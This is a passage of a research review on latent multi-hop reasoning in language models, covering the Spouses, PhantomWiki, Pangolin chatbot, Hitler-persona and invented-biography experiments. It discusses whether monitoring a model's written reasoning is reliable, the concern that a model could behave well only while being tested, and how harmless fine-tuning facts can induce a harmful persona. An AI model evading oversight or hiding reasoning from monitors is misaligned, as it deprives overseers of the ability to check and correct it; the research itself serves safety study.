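A 2025 revision, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, contains the same Spouses experiment with the same result but draws a different conclusion. Balesni and colleagues had since found that models can sometimes answer directly when one of the two facts is invented and the other is one they had already learned, which rules out a general inability. They dropped the word "curse" from the title, marked the 2024 abstract as outdated, and now write that language models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning".

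They softened other claims too. In 2024 they wrote that models could combine facts only if they had seen them together, but they dropped the "only" in the revision. They no longer present the results on real-world facts as support for a general limit. They warn that models may have memorised some of the answers, and they note that the gap between direct and step-by-step answers may be shrinking as models grow. They also withdrew the reassuring conclusion about safety, and now say that the Spouses results alone could mislead people into thinking that monitoring a model's written reasoning is highly reliable. Results from later models support this caution. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions without writing out the steps, when it already knew the underlying facts.

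Shi still uses the term "two-hop curse", although it has been withdrawn, and applies it to questions that combine one invented fact with one familiar fact. Balesni and colleagues found that models can succeed on these questions.

Some readers thought the revision went too far in the other direction. In the forum discussion of the paper, one commenter objected to the advice that researchers should move from two-hop questions to tests on whole tasks, arguing that basic findings about how models learn remain valuable and that more failures like the reversal curse might still be found. Balesni and colleagues conceded that they might have "over-updated a bit" after unexpected results. They gave two reasons for not drawing conclusions about the monitoring of real systems from their experiment. It used simple questions and models that weren't the most advanced, and they couldn't cleanly explain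 the results.

### Too few facts about each spouse

Balesni and colleagues respond to the objection that fine-tuning differs from the way models normally learn facts. They argue that the 30 wordings taught the models the facts themselves rather than particular sentences, and cite the models' success when they write out the steps as evidence. They add that the reversal curse affects facts from both pretraining and fine-tuning, which suggests that models store both in similar ways. In their preliminary experiments, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of rewordings didn't explain why models fail here but sometimes succeed when one fact is familiar.

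A more specific limitation is that the models read little about each spouse. Hay appears in two single facts, one about being Russ's spouse and one about being born in Showing, and in at most one two-hop combination. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* had found that the ratio of combined to single facts affects whether small models learn to combine facts. Balesni and colleagues kept this ratio fixed and acknowledge that their training may therefore have done too little to encourage a general method.

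One forum commenter proposed a related explanation, that a model trained on only two facts about Hay may never form a concept of Hay that connects them, whereas Python and Finland appear in thousands of contexts in its training data. Balesni and colleagues found this plausible but said they had no good explanation for the difference between real and invented facts.

About six months later, the same commenter reported informal experiments with a matching game. Each set contained six items, such as a country, a colour and an animal, and the model had to learn which items belonged together. There are 30 ways to ask for one item of a set given another, and a small model trained on 12 of them could answer the rest. On average, each item was the question in two trained pairs and the answer in two more, while Hay is the question once and the answer once. This fits the idea that a bridge entity needs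 more connections. But the commenter hadn't published a write-up, and another model failed at the game when trained with a method that updates only a small set of added parameters.

Changing the order of training doesn't seem to be enough. Another commenter suggested teaching the single facts first and the solved two-hop questions afterwards. Balesni and colleagues recalled trying this with the Spouses data without success, and the commenter later failed with it too. The researchers suspect that a model may need diverse enough data before it learns to combine facts at all, and that the order could start to matter after that.

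A third commenter cited their own work, *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, which suggests that a model must learn a fact twice, once for each position in the chain, to use it in direct two-hop answers. The commenter reported that, with invented facts, a model could combine a new pair only if it had already seen the first fact as the first hop of one solved two-hop question and the second fact as the second hop of another.

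None of the 243 test couples in the Spouses data meets this condition, because none of their facts appear in a solved two-hop question. To meet it, the training data would need more relations, such as the profession of Russ's spouse and the birthplace of another character's teacher, where that teacher is Hay. The question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse would still be new, but the model would have practised using each fact in the right position.

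The commenter noted that this can't be the full explanation either. Models sometimes answer correctly when the first fact is invented and the second is familiar. They may well have used the familiar fact as a second hop during pretraining, but the invented fact has never been part of any two-hop question.

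## Three settings in which models do combine facts about characters

In the Spouses experiment, both facts about a couple were new to the models, and no training document contained both. Balesni and colleagues also tried three easier conditions, in which they put both facts in the same training document, put both in the prompt, or made one a real fact that the model already knew. In each condition, the models got some direct answers right. Whether they did so by combining facts depends on how else they could have reached the answers.

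### Both facts in one training document

Balesni and colleagues kept the couples and the solved examples from the Spouses experiment and changed only the layout of the training text. For example, a document that stated Russ's marriage to Hay now also gave Hay's birthplace. Llama 3 8B then answered some of the test questions directly, after answering none that way when the facts were in separate documents.

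Real documents rarely put two related facts side by side, so the researchers also tried inserting other text between them. Sentences about the couple's heights and climbing trips made little difference, but facts about other couples did. In those documents, a user asks who several people are married to and where the spouses were born, and the reply lists all the marriages before any birthplace. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance with three other couples in the list, and dropped to chance with ten, although the loss was still lower than on shuffled answers.

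Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model may answer without combining facts. When it predicts "Showing" during training, it has already read both "Hay" and "Russ" in the same document, so training can strengthen a direct link from Russ to Showing. The model could then answer the test question using only that link. The four-person recipe prevents this shortcut by keeping the facts of a chain in separate documents. The researchers present this explanation as speculation and still count the result as latent two-hop reasoning.

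The results with inserted text fit a direct link well. Heights and climbing trips add no competing cities, whereas a list of eleven couples puts eleven cities after Russ's name. The better loss is also consistent with a direct link. If the 243 test couples all have different cities, a model that gives each city equal probability has a loss of ln 243, or about 5.5. A model that had learned only that Russ goes with one of the eleven cities in his document could reach a loss of ln 11, or about 2.4, without using Hay.

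Reversing the order of the two facts would help show whether a model combines them or relies on a direct link from Russ to Showing. If a document gave Hay's birthplace before the marriage, "Showing" would come before "Russ", and training could not build that link. Each fact would still run in the direction that the question needs, so a model that combines the facts should still succeed, while a model that relies on the direct link should fail. Balesni and colleagues always put the marriage first, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

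### Both facts in the prompt

A model can't have learned a direct link in training if the characters first appear in its prompt. Balesni and colleagues took models that hadn't been trained on the Spouses data, gave them a prompt with the facts about one couple and ten distractor couples in random order, and asked the two-hop question. Some direct answers were correct here too. The researchers suggest that this setting is easier because the model doesn't have to retrieve anything from its weights. Its attention layers, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, can draw on both facts at once.

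However, the baseline is higher in this test. The prompt names eleven birthplaces, so a model that copied one at random would be right 9% of the time. Balesni and colleagues describe the accuracy as "non-zero", which is a weak claim because copying alone can produce non-zero accuracy.

Allen-Zhu ran a test with a clearer baseline in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The question asks for the birth year of someone in the second group, so the model has to find the matching person and then that person's birth year. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. The prompt is about 100 tokens long.

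He tried this on language models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters that he had trained from scratch on one trillion tokens of web text. Some were transformers, the standard design for language models, and others used designs that need less computation and compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory. Only the transformers with eight billion parameters did clearly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing, scoring about 50%. All the others scored within five percentage points of guessing. The large transformers' advantage mostly vanished when he mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the prompt.

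If a model follows the chain on a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/3, so a model can be expected to score 50% by following the chain on only 25% of the questions. The models could easily find single facts. When the prompt stated five people's birth years and the question asked for one of them, every model scored at least 99% without background text, and the transformers still scored at least 99% with 500 tokens of it.

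These models were trained on relatively little text, about a fifteenth of what Llama 3.1 8B was trained on, and Allen-Zhu tested them before any fine-tuning. The result therefore shows how slowly the skill emerges from ordinary web text, and it doesn't set a limit for models of this size. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters learned multi-hop retrieval almost perfectly when its training data contained many examples of it. He recommends adding such examples early in pretraining.

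### Longer chains in a fictional universe

The birth-year test stops at two hops. Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues built a generator for much longer chains, which they describe in *PhantomWiki* (2025). For every evaluation, it creates a new universe of characters, so no model can have read about them before:

1. It draws family trees, adds random friendships and gives each character a name, a date of birth, a job and a hobby. There are over 300 jobs and 600 hobbies.
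2. It writes a short article about each character from fixed templates, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." In early trials, a language model wrote the articles, but it introduced factual errors.
3. It builds questions by nesting one description inside another, for example "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?"
4. A logic program works out every correct answer from the underlying facts.

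A question's difficulty is the number of steps needed to answer it from the articles, which mention only immediate relatives and friends. Finding a nephew takes two steps, first to a sibling and then to the sibling's son, and finding a second cousin takes five.

A question can have several correct answers, so Gong and colleagues score replies with F1, which penalises both missing and wrong names. If David has three nephews and a model names two of them and nobody else, every name it gives is correct but it has found only two thirds of the nephews, so its F1 is 80%.

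They tested four models that were current in early 2025, with every article in the prompt. One version of the prompt added only the question, and the other also included ten solved examples with written steps.

| Model | 50 characters, question only | 50 characters, with examples | 500 characters, question only | 500 characters, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 51% | 17% | 41% |
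| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 48% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 35% | 17% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 42% | 52% | 18% | 20% |

These averages include questions with up to about 20 steps. All four models were close to perfect on the easiest questions, but their scores fell as the number of steps grew. When the prompt contained only the question, scores fell steeply for every model except DeepSeek-R1-32B, which is trained to write out its reasoning. Adding the solved examples slowed the decline, but scores still approached zero at around 15 steps.

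Scores would fall somewhat on longer chains even if models had no particular trouble combining facts, because small errors add up. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes two steps in 81% of cases, ten steps in 35% and fifteen in 21%. Longer chains also tend to branch, since a character may have several friends and each friend several nephews. The falling scores therefore don't show that models have a separate difficulty combining facts. The scores also come mostly from models that could write out their steps.

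With 5,000 characters, the articles no longer fit into the prompt, so the model needs a search tool. One common method searches once for the four articles that best match the question, and it reached an F1 of at most 10%. If the question is about the nephew of David's friend, that search may find David's article but is unlikely to find the friend's, because the question doesn't name the friend. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 37% when it could search repeatedly, choosing each search after reading the previous result.

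### Training on fictional characters

Several of the same researchers then used such universes to train models. For *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 questions from 31 universes of 25 characters each. They trained small models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and the more successful attempts are made more likely. The articles were in the prompt and the model wrote out its reasoning, but the reward depended only on its final answer.

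The researchers then tested the models on five sets of questions built from Wikipedia and a related database, Wikidata, again with the relevant passages in the prompt. Scores rose on all five. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, F1 rose by 56% to 131% relative to a low starting point. On MuSiQue, where questions take two to four hops, the model started at 14%, so even a 131% gain would have raised its score only to about 32%.

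The fictional articles contain nothing that helps with questions about the real world, so the models must have learned something more general. To test whether they had only learned the right answer format, Kabra and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for formatting alone. This did not improve Qwen3-0.6B, but it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on HotpotQA, a set of two-hop questions, from 2% to 43%. Part of Qwen2.5's improvement therefore came from formatting.

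As training went on, the written reasoning steps contained more of the correct intermediate answers, although the models were not rewarded for them. The models also got better at questions about new universes, including questions with more steps than they had seen in training.

The effect also appears without fictional characters. When Kabra and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B on invented arithmetic problems instead, its HotpotQA score rose from 36% to 48%. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same problems raised the score only to 40%, even though it improved the model's arithmetic more. So the models may have learned to work more carefully through any problem with several steps. Training on real questions of the same kind as the test still worked better than training on fictional ones.

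These gains are in written reasoning about facts in the prompt, and they don't show that a model trained this way would be better at answering directly from memorised facts. A follow-up, *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), extends the method to models that search for the articles themselves, with chains of up to seven hops, so the reasoning is spread over several searches.

### One invented fact and one real fact

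The best evidence that models can combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps comes from pairing an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues created 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts that connect invented people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one dataset at a time and then asked about the real thing without naming it, for instance who created Nadia's favourite language. The answer is Martin Odersky, whom the model knows as Scala's creator only from its original training.

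The training data contained no two-hop questions, and the researchers didn't reword the facts. Instead they trained for 20 passes through the data with a carefully chosen learning rate. Altogether they asked 63 types of question, two to four for most datasets, and averaged the results:

| What the model had to recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The invented fact | over 99% |
| The real fact, with the real thing named | about 65% |
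| Both, in a direct answer | about 20% |

The 20% understates how often the model combined facts that it knew, because it often didn't know the real fact. If knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other, the model knew both for about 0.99 × 0.65, or 64%, of the questions. If all its correct direct answers were among these, it correctly answered 0.20 / 0.64, or about 31%, of those questions. The compositionality gap is then about 69%.

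The second assumption is generous. If the model also guessed correctly on 10% of the questions for which it lacked a fact, those guesses would account for 3.6 of the 20 percentage points, and the share would fall to about 26%. Shi's later run on the same data gives about 25% before any allowance for guessing. Results also differ greatly between categories of question, which the average does not show.

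Balesni and colleagues argue that no shortcut could produce these results. Nobody had written about Nadia before the experiment, so the model can't have read her name next to Odersky's. The fine-tuning text names only her favourite language and never its creator, so it can't have taught the model a direct link like the one that may have formed between Russ and Showing. Guessing frequent answers can't explain the success either, because the model's loss on the correct answers was well below its loss when the same answers were shuffled among the questions.

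One gap remains in this argument, because a model may be able to guess a character's country of birth from their name. Nadia's surname is partly Finnish, and the researchers mention Finland as an example of a country of birth in their data. If names and countries match in this way, a model could answer a question about the country without using the invented fact, as with the original version of PersonaQA. Shuffling the answers doesn't control for this, but testing the model before fine-tuning would. The problem is limited to categories such as countries, since a model can't guess someone's favourite programming language from their surname.

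The model can often reason with the fact it learned about Nadia in fine-tuning. This also rules out a simple explanation for the failure with two invented facts, that fine-tuning stores facts in a form that a model can recite but not use in further reasoning.

The real facts may differ in how usable they are. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates a model's facts into "active" ones, which support further inferences, and "inert" ones, which the model can only recall. How easily a linear probe could read a fact from the model's activations before fine-tuning was a good predictor of whether the fact was active, and it predicted generalisation better than recall did. The study tested statistical guesses from known facts, not two-hop questions, but a similar difference could explain some of the cases in which Llama knew both facts and still failed.

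### How a new fact connects to old knowledge

Balesni and colleagues adapted their design from Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), who set out in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* to explain how models combine facts in this way. In that paper's standard example, a model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and then has to complete a sentence about the language spoken in his city. The right completion is "Japanese".

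They propose that this requires components in different parts of the network to work together. A component is either an attention head, which moves information between words, or an MLP, a block that processes the model's representation of each word separately. Fine-tuning stores the link from John Doe to Tokyo in a few "informative" components. "Upstream" components process the question and pass a representation of John Doe to the informative ones, which output Tokyo. "Downstream" components then turn Tokyo into Japanese. Fine-tuning makes no important changes to the upstream and downstream components, because the model acquired them in pretraining.

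To find the informative components, Feng and colleagues compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They score each component C by

I(C) = R(C fine-tuned) − R(original)

R measures how well the model does on the right answer, for example by the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Japanese". In the first term, component C has its fine-tuned weights while the rest of the network keeps its original ones. A high score means that the change in this component alone makes the right answer more likely. For downstream components, the researchers keep the component's original weights, feed it the input it would receive in the fine-tuned model, and measure how much its new output improves R. Testing every component would take a lot of computation, so they use an approximation.

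They built two datasets, one with the new fact as the first hop and one with it as the second:

| New fact | Question | Bridge entity | Layers that have to learn the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Doe lives in Tokyo | Which language do people speak in John Doe's city? | Tokyo | early |
| The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe | Who is the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple? | Tokyo | late |

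OLMo-7b, a seven-billion-parameter model, learned to combine facts in both cases although it trained only on the new facts. Feng and colleagues measured this by ranking all the possible answers by probability and recording the rank of the right one, which improved during training. Like the loss, this measure captures partial progress, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the model ranked the right answer first.

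The last column of the table comes from experiments that fine-tuned only some of the layers. Training the early layers helped with the question about John Doe's language but not the one about the mayor, while training the late layers helped with the mayor question but not the language one. This fits the fixed order of the layers, since the model needs the new fact for the first step of the language question and the second step of the mayor question.

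Ordinary fine-tuning stores a fact in both early and late layers, which explains how one training sentence can support both kinds of question. Feng and colleagues point out that methods that try to correct a model's knowledge by editing a few layers may therefore leave another copy of the old fact untouched. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also finds two routes to fine-tuned facts, but separates them by position in the text. A model can retrieve the information while it processes a person's name, or at the last word before the answer. Sometimes either route alone is enough, and sometimes the model needs both.

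Feng and colleagues also suggest that a model acquires the upstream and downstream components when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. If a model has learned that a woman lives in Tokyo and is then trained on a sentence saying that people in her city speak Japanese, it can predict "Japanese" better by using the stored city, and training strengthens the components that do this. If the consequence comes first, the model has no stored fact to use and can only memorise the sentence.

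This predicts that the order of the training data matters. To test it, they trained existing models further on new facts and their consequences. The models failed to combine facts when all the consequences came before the facts. In a second test, they transferred the newly learned components to another version of the model by adding and subtracting weights. That version then predicted consequences that fitted the transferred components but were false. They saw both effects in OLMo-7b and in similarly sized models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

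Balesni and colleagues caution that these results concern only one type of link, between a person and a city. Their own 17 datasets cover many more types, but the invented fact is always the first hop. The evidence that a model can use a new fact as the second hop therefore comes mainly from the questions about cities.

The account by Feng and colleagues also doesn't explain why models fail with two invented facts. If fine-tuning stores both Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace in early and late layers, the model should be able to use the early copy of the marriage and then the late copy of the birthplace. But it fails even when the marriages are trained into early layers and the birthplaces into later ones. Teaching the single facts before the solved two-hop questions, the order that Feng and colleagues found necessary, didn't help either. Something else must stop the model from using the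 second fact, and experiments on small transformers trained only on artificial facts show more clearly what it is.

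## Fictional chatbots: whether scattered descriptions change behaviour

The two-hop questions so far ask a model to name something, such as a city or the creator of a programming language. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues tested whether facts from training can also change how a model behaves. They trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots and then prompted them to reply as those chatbots. One chatbot, Pangolin, answers every question in German. The training text has no examples of Pangolin speaking German, and the test prompt doesn't mention German. To pass, the model has to answer "What's the weather like?" with something like "Es ist sonnig."

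The researchers were thinking of safety tests. A model may have been trained on papers that describe such a test, and if it can use that information when it is tested, it could behave well only while someone is checking. They called this ability to use information from training "out-of-context reasoning", taking "out-of-context" from earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. The context is the prompt and whatever the model has written so far.

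Evans, who managed the project, now uses the term for any conclusion a model reaches through non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the context. The model may do this reasoning during training or while computing its reply. A correct direct answer to a two-hop question is one example. In another kind, which Evans calls inductive, a model trains on many separate facts, infers the structure behind them and can then describe it.

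### One fact: Pangolin speaks German

Berglund and colleagues wrote five descriptions of each of ten fictional chatbots by hand, then had ChatGPT expand them to 300 per chatbot. One description reads "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They tested models on seven of the chatbots and added 50 demonstrations for each of the other three, so that the models could learn that a chatbot's description predicts its behaviour. This made 10 × 300 + 3 × 50 = 3,150 documents.

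Rewording the descriptions was again essential. The largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% after training on identical copies of one description per chatbot, 17% with 300 different wordings, and 37% with the demonstrations as well.

Accuracy also rose with size, from 10% for the smallest of four GPT-3 models to 14%, 29% and 37%. The average hides large differences between the chatbots:

| Chatbot | Task | Smallest GPT-3 | Largest GPT-3 |
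|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always say "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 60% | 100% |
| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 0% | 70% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 0% | 60% |
| Narwhal | Say whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 10% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in a text | 0% | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

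Quokka's sentence is part of its description, so a model can pass that task by reciting what it read. Without Quokka, the four models average about 2%, 2%, 18% and 25%. The two smaller models therefore succeeded almost entirely by reciting, and the trend with size is clearer than in the published averages. The models failed completely on Pangolin, the paper's main example, in this version of the test.

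### Two facts: Latent makes Pangolin

In the two-hop version, the prompt describes the chatbot without naming it, either as "Latent's AI assistant", after the invented company that makes Pangolin, or as the assistant with a 64k context window (the amount of text it can handle). The researchers added 200 documents per chatbot that link its name to these two descriptions. None of those documents mentions the chatbot's task, so the model has to connect Latent to Pangolin and Pangolin to German, then reply in German.

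The best average was 9%, from a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters. Most scores were close to zero except on the German task, where, with one prompt, GPT-3 models replied correctly to most questions. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this. But training on hundreds of sentences about German might have made a model more likely to reply in German whichever company the prompt named. Naming the makers of the other chatbots in the same prompt would distinguish between the two explanations.

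These were base models, trained only to predict text, from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The 9% is also weak evidence that models can chain two invented facts. When some of the same researchers ran the more controlled Spouses test, direct answers stayed at chance.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reused Pangolin with GPT-4o and reversed the task. They trained the model on descriptions of three chatbots, showed it a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name. It called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no replies. GPT-4o failed the test for the other two chatbots, one that gives wrong yes/no answers and one, Axolotl, that uses words beginning with vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed it for all three.

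The model may have gone from the German replies to the description "answers in German" and from there to the name. Imran and colleagues point out that a simple association between German and Pangolin would also be enough to produce the name. The two words occur together in the training documents, so two-hop experiments would try to exclude this kind of shortcut. Imran and colleagues suggest that questions such as "Which chatbot would not have written these replies?" could distinguish the two explanations, because an association alone can't answer them.

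### Stating a fact and acting on it

A model can recall how Pangolin behaves without behaving that way itself. Berglund and colleagues tested their models' recall of the descriptions with prompts that were not in the training data. Given enough data, even the smallest GPT-3 model recalled the descriptions about as well as the largest, although it could hardly act on them.

A question about Pangolin's language indicates which fact to retrieve, but when the question is about the weather, the model has to recognise that the description applies to its own reply. It also needs the skill to carry out the task. A model may have learned that Aardvark gives calling codes but not have learned the code for Zimbabwe. It may also describe the behaviour instead of showing it, as in an example from the researchers' grading instructions where the reply to "Is Australia a continent?" is that Albatross is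 programmed to answer incorrectly.

To act on two combined facts, a model must make both hops and then change its behaviour to match. If a model doesn't answer in German as Latent's assistant, it may have failed to identify Pangolin, or it may have identified Pangolin but still answered in English. Asking the model which language Latent's assistant speaks would help distinguish these cases.

A model can also pass the behavioural test and fail the verbal one. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o for seven rounds on replies in which more and more words began with a vowel. The model's replies came to resemble Axolotl's, but after the second round it called itself Axolotl less and less often, and by the sixth it did so less often than before the first round. It may have forgotten the descriptions as it trained on new data.

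The descriptions still had an effect. Half of the words in the model's replies began with a vowel after four rounds, whereas a model that had never read about Axolotl needed seven. Berglund and colleagues had found something similar with reinforcement learning. They rewarded a small LLaMA model for film reviews written as Pangolin:

reward = positivity of the review (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

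Models trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon found the bonus and wrote 88% of their reviews in German after 500 training steps. Models trained on the same data without those descriptions never found it. So a description that doesn't change behaviour by itself can still influence what a model learns later.

### Harmless facts that add up to one person

Betley and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that a model can change its behaviour even when no training document describes the new behaviour. They wrote 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, including one that gives Wagner as the speaker's favourite music. Each answer is harmless and true of many people, and none identifies him on its own. A model fine-tuned on these questions and answers took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers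 use the term "weird generalization" for such broad changes after narrow training.

When another group repeated the fine-tuning with GPT-4.1, the model identified itself as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the 90 facts and 99% after five.

A two-hop question chains two facts in order, whereas the biographical facts all point to the same person. A simple way to describe how they add up is to multiply the odds:

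odds after n facts = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is the probability of the fact if the speaker is Hitler, divided by its probability if the speaker is someone else. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 10,000 and each fact is ten times more likely for Hitler. If the facts are independent, four of them make the odds even and six make them 100 to 1. The order doesn't matter, and a missing fact only weakens the case. The model need not do this calculation, but the example shows how several facts can together identify the speaker even if none of them could alone.

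The model then needs a second step, from the identity to Hitler's opinions, which it learned in pretraining. This makes the experiment similar to the questions that combine an invented fact with a familiar one.

The effect doesn't require fine-tuning. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) put up to 32 biographical facts about a historical figure in the prompt without naming the figure, and the model adopted the persona more often as the number of facts grew. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses a similar test with 16 facts per persona, but the facts include the persona's name. If one of the 16 facts gives the name, a random draw of four contains it a quarter of the time, and the model then doesn't have to infer the identity.

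A model can adopt a persona without accepting the persona's view of the world. Sturgeon and colleagues collected false statements that figures such as Darwin would have believed, for instance that light travels through an invisible aether. They used probes to measure whether Llama 3.3 70B internally represented these statements as true, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 is typical of true ones.

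They also fine-tuned copies of the model on 300 answers in each character's voice. These copies claimed the character's identity 98% of the time, but the false beliefs moved only 0.05 towards "true". When told that many experts disagreed, they stood by those beliefs in 14% of cases. A more intensive method, training on a written account of the character and on the character's descriptions of itself, raised the 14% to 62% and the shift from 0.05 to 0.12.

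The probes may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. These models also learned from in-character answers, so the results don't show how deeply a model adopts a persona it has pieced together from harmless facts in fine-tuning.

### What this means for documents about an assistant

Some developers now train models on documents about the character they want an assistant to have. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses such documents in the first of three training stages. They describe a constitution, a set of rules for the model. The model then trains on example answers that follow the rules, and finally on rewards from a second model that checks its answers against the rules. The chatbot experiments suggest that the later stages may be needed, because models often recalled a description without acting on it.

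*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this with a real assistant. The experimenters trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 holds a certain false belief, such as that lipoic acid plays no part in a particular enzyme reaction. The documents also stated that the belief was wrong. Afterwards, the model reported that Qwen3 holds the belief, whatever name the prompt gave the model. It was more likely to answer questions as if the belief were true when the prompt identified it as Qwen3, though still only some of the time. It did so less often when the belief could harm the user, such as a false claim about when a toxic gas can form.

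Another of their tests requires the model to act on two facts together. They taught it that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024, and they taught it about events from 2025. A model that predicts how Qwen3 would behave should decline to discuss those events. The model declined 5% of the time when told it was Qwen3 and 2% when told it was Claude, a different company's assistant. This small difference is at best weak evidence that the model combined the facts. The experimenters consider their overall results negative because they had thought a much stronger effect was plausible. They also caution that the model may treat "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a role.

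*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether the effects last. In some experiments, documents about a constitution improved behaviour in new situations, and the improvement persisted after later reinforcement learning. In others, the effect depended on details of the training. Models can also learn the content imperfectly when documents contain negations, which is a problem for any text that lists what an assistant does not do.

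Developers therefore have to test behaviour, because a model that can recite its rules may not follow them. They also can't rely on screening documents one at a time, since each of the 90 facts about Hitler would pass. But the Hitler result doesn't show that a model will chain separate statements about itself. If one document says a company makes the assistant and another says the company's assistants never give medical advice, the model may never apply the rule to itself. Stating the rule and the assistant's name in the same document is safer.

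## 100,000 invented biographies: what exposure in pretraining buys and costs

Stating a combined fact outright teaches a model that one fact. Reading many such statements would be much more useful if it also taught the model to combine facts about other people. Karmim and colleagues tested whether it does by training models from scratch on text about 100,000 invented people, with two-hop text about only half of them.

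### Two groups of 50,000 people

Each invented person has six attributes (birthday, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and city of work), one friend and one enemy. Karmim and colleagues split the people into two groups of 50,000 and chose everyone's friend and enemy from their own group. The training data includes single-fact biographies of all 100,000 people, but two-hop text about only one group, the "exposed" people. An exposed person's friend and enemy are also exposed, so unexposed people never appear in the two-hop text.

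Each person has 16 two-hop questions, because their friend and enemy each have six attributes and a friend and an enemy of their own. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people, then tested it on the other 12,500 and on the unexposed group.

The main model has 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest version of GPT-2. When pretrained only on the biographies, it answered 97% of one-hop questions and about 1% of two-hop questions in both groups. It scored about 1% even on the two-hop questions included in its fine-tuning. The fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters, which apparently couldn't store 600,000 answers. Any score well above 1% therefore depends on the pretraining data.

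Karmim and colleagues tried adding nine kinds of text. Some of it is ordinary sentences, and some is structured records in which special markers label the person, the relation and the value. The two-hop text either names the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") or leaves it out ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"). Whenever they added two-hop text, it made up 70% of the model's training text.

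| Text added to the biographies | Two-hop, exposed | One-hop, exposed | One-hop, unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 97% | 97% |
| Single facts as records | 1% | 97% | 97% |
| Two-hop sentences, bridge unnamed | 54% | 83% | 75% |
| Two-hop sentences, bridge named | 2% | 96% | 89% |
| Two-hop records, bridge unnamed | 71% | 96% | 40% |
| Two-hop records, bridge named | 2% | 97% | 37% |
| Two-hop records of both kinds | 69% | 98% | 48% |
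| Two-hop sentences of both kinds | 68% | 89% | 79% |
| All four kinds of two-hop text | 76% | 99% | 82% |
| The mixture with the most distinct text | 71% | 98% | 80% |

The scores for exposed people come from the 12,500 whose questions were left out of fine-tuning. On two-hop questions about unexposed people, the models scored 1% or 2% in every condition. They also scored 1% or 2% on three-hop questions, such as where the enemy of Marcus's friend was born, even for exposed people.

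The contrast between the groups also appeared in a network of almost the same size built like Meta's Llama models, so it doesn't depend on the details of GPT-2's design. Several kinds of text again produced correct two-hop answers about exposed people, but none did for unexposed people. Larger baselines, with up to 774 million parameters, didn't close the gap either. But these larger models were trained only on the biographies, so they don't show whether two-hop text would carry over to new people in a larger model.

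### What the added text gives away

The questions behind the 76% are new only relative to the fine-tuning data, although Karmim and colleagues interpret the result as transfer to new questions about exposed people. The researchers drew the added text from the whole exposed group and separated training people from test people only for the fine-tuning. One of the paper's examples of this text, the sentence about Marcus's friend and Ashford, contains the answer to a two-hop question about Marcus. A model asked where Marcus's friend was born has therefore probably read the answer in pretraining.

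The amount of text supports the same conclusion. There are 800,000 two-hop facts about exposed people (50,000 × 16), and the sentences without a bridge entity added about 70 million distinct tokens, or about 87 per fact. The sentence about Marcus takes about a dozen tokens, so the added text was long enough to state every two-hop fact several times.

So the 76% may come from recall of stored pairings, such as Marcus's friend with Ashford, without any use of Delia Crane. The score fell to 2% when the text named her, which fits this explanation. When her name is in the text, the model can predict "Ashford" from what it has learned about her birthplace. If the text leaves her out, the model has to produce "Ashford" directly from the words about Marcus's friend, which the test also requires. But the same result would follow if the model had learned to find Delia internally, because only the text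 without her name gives it practice at that.

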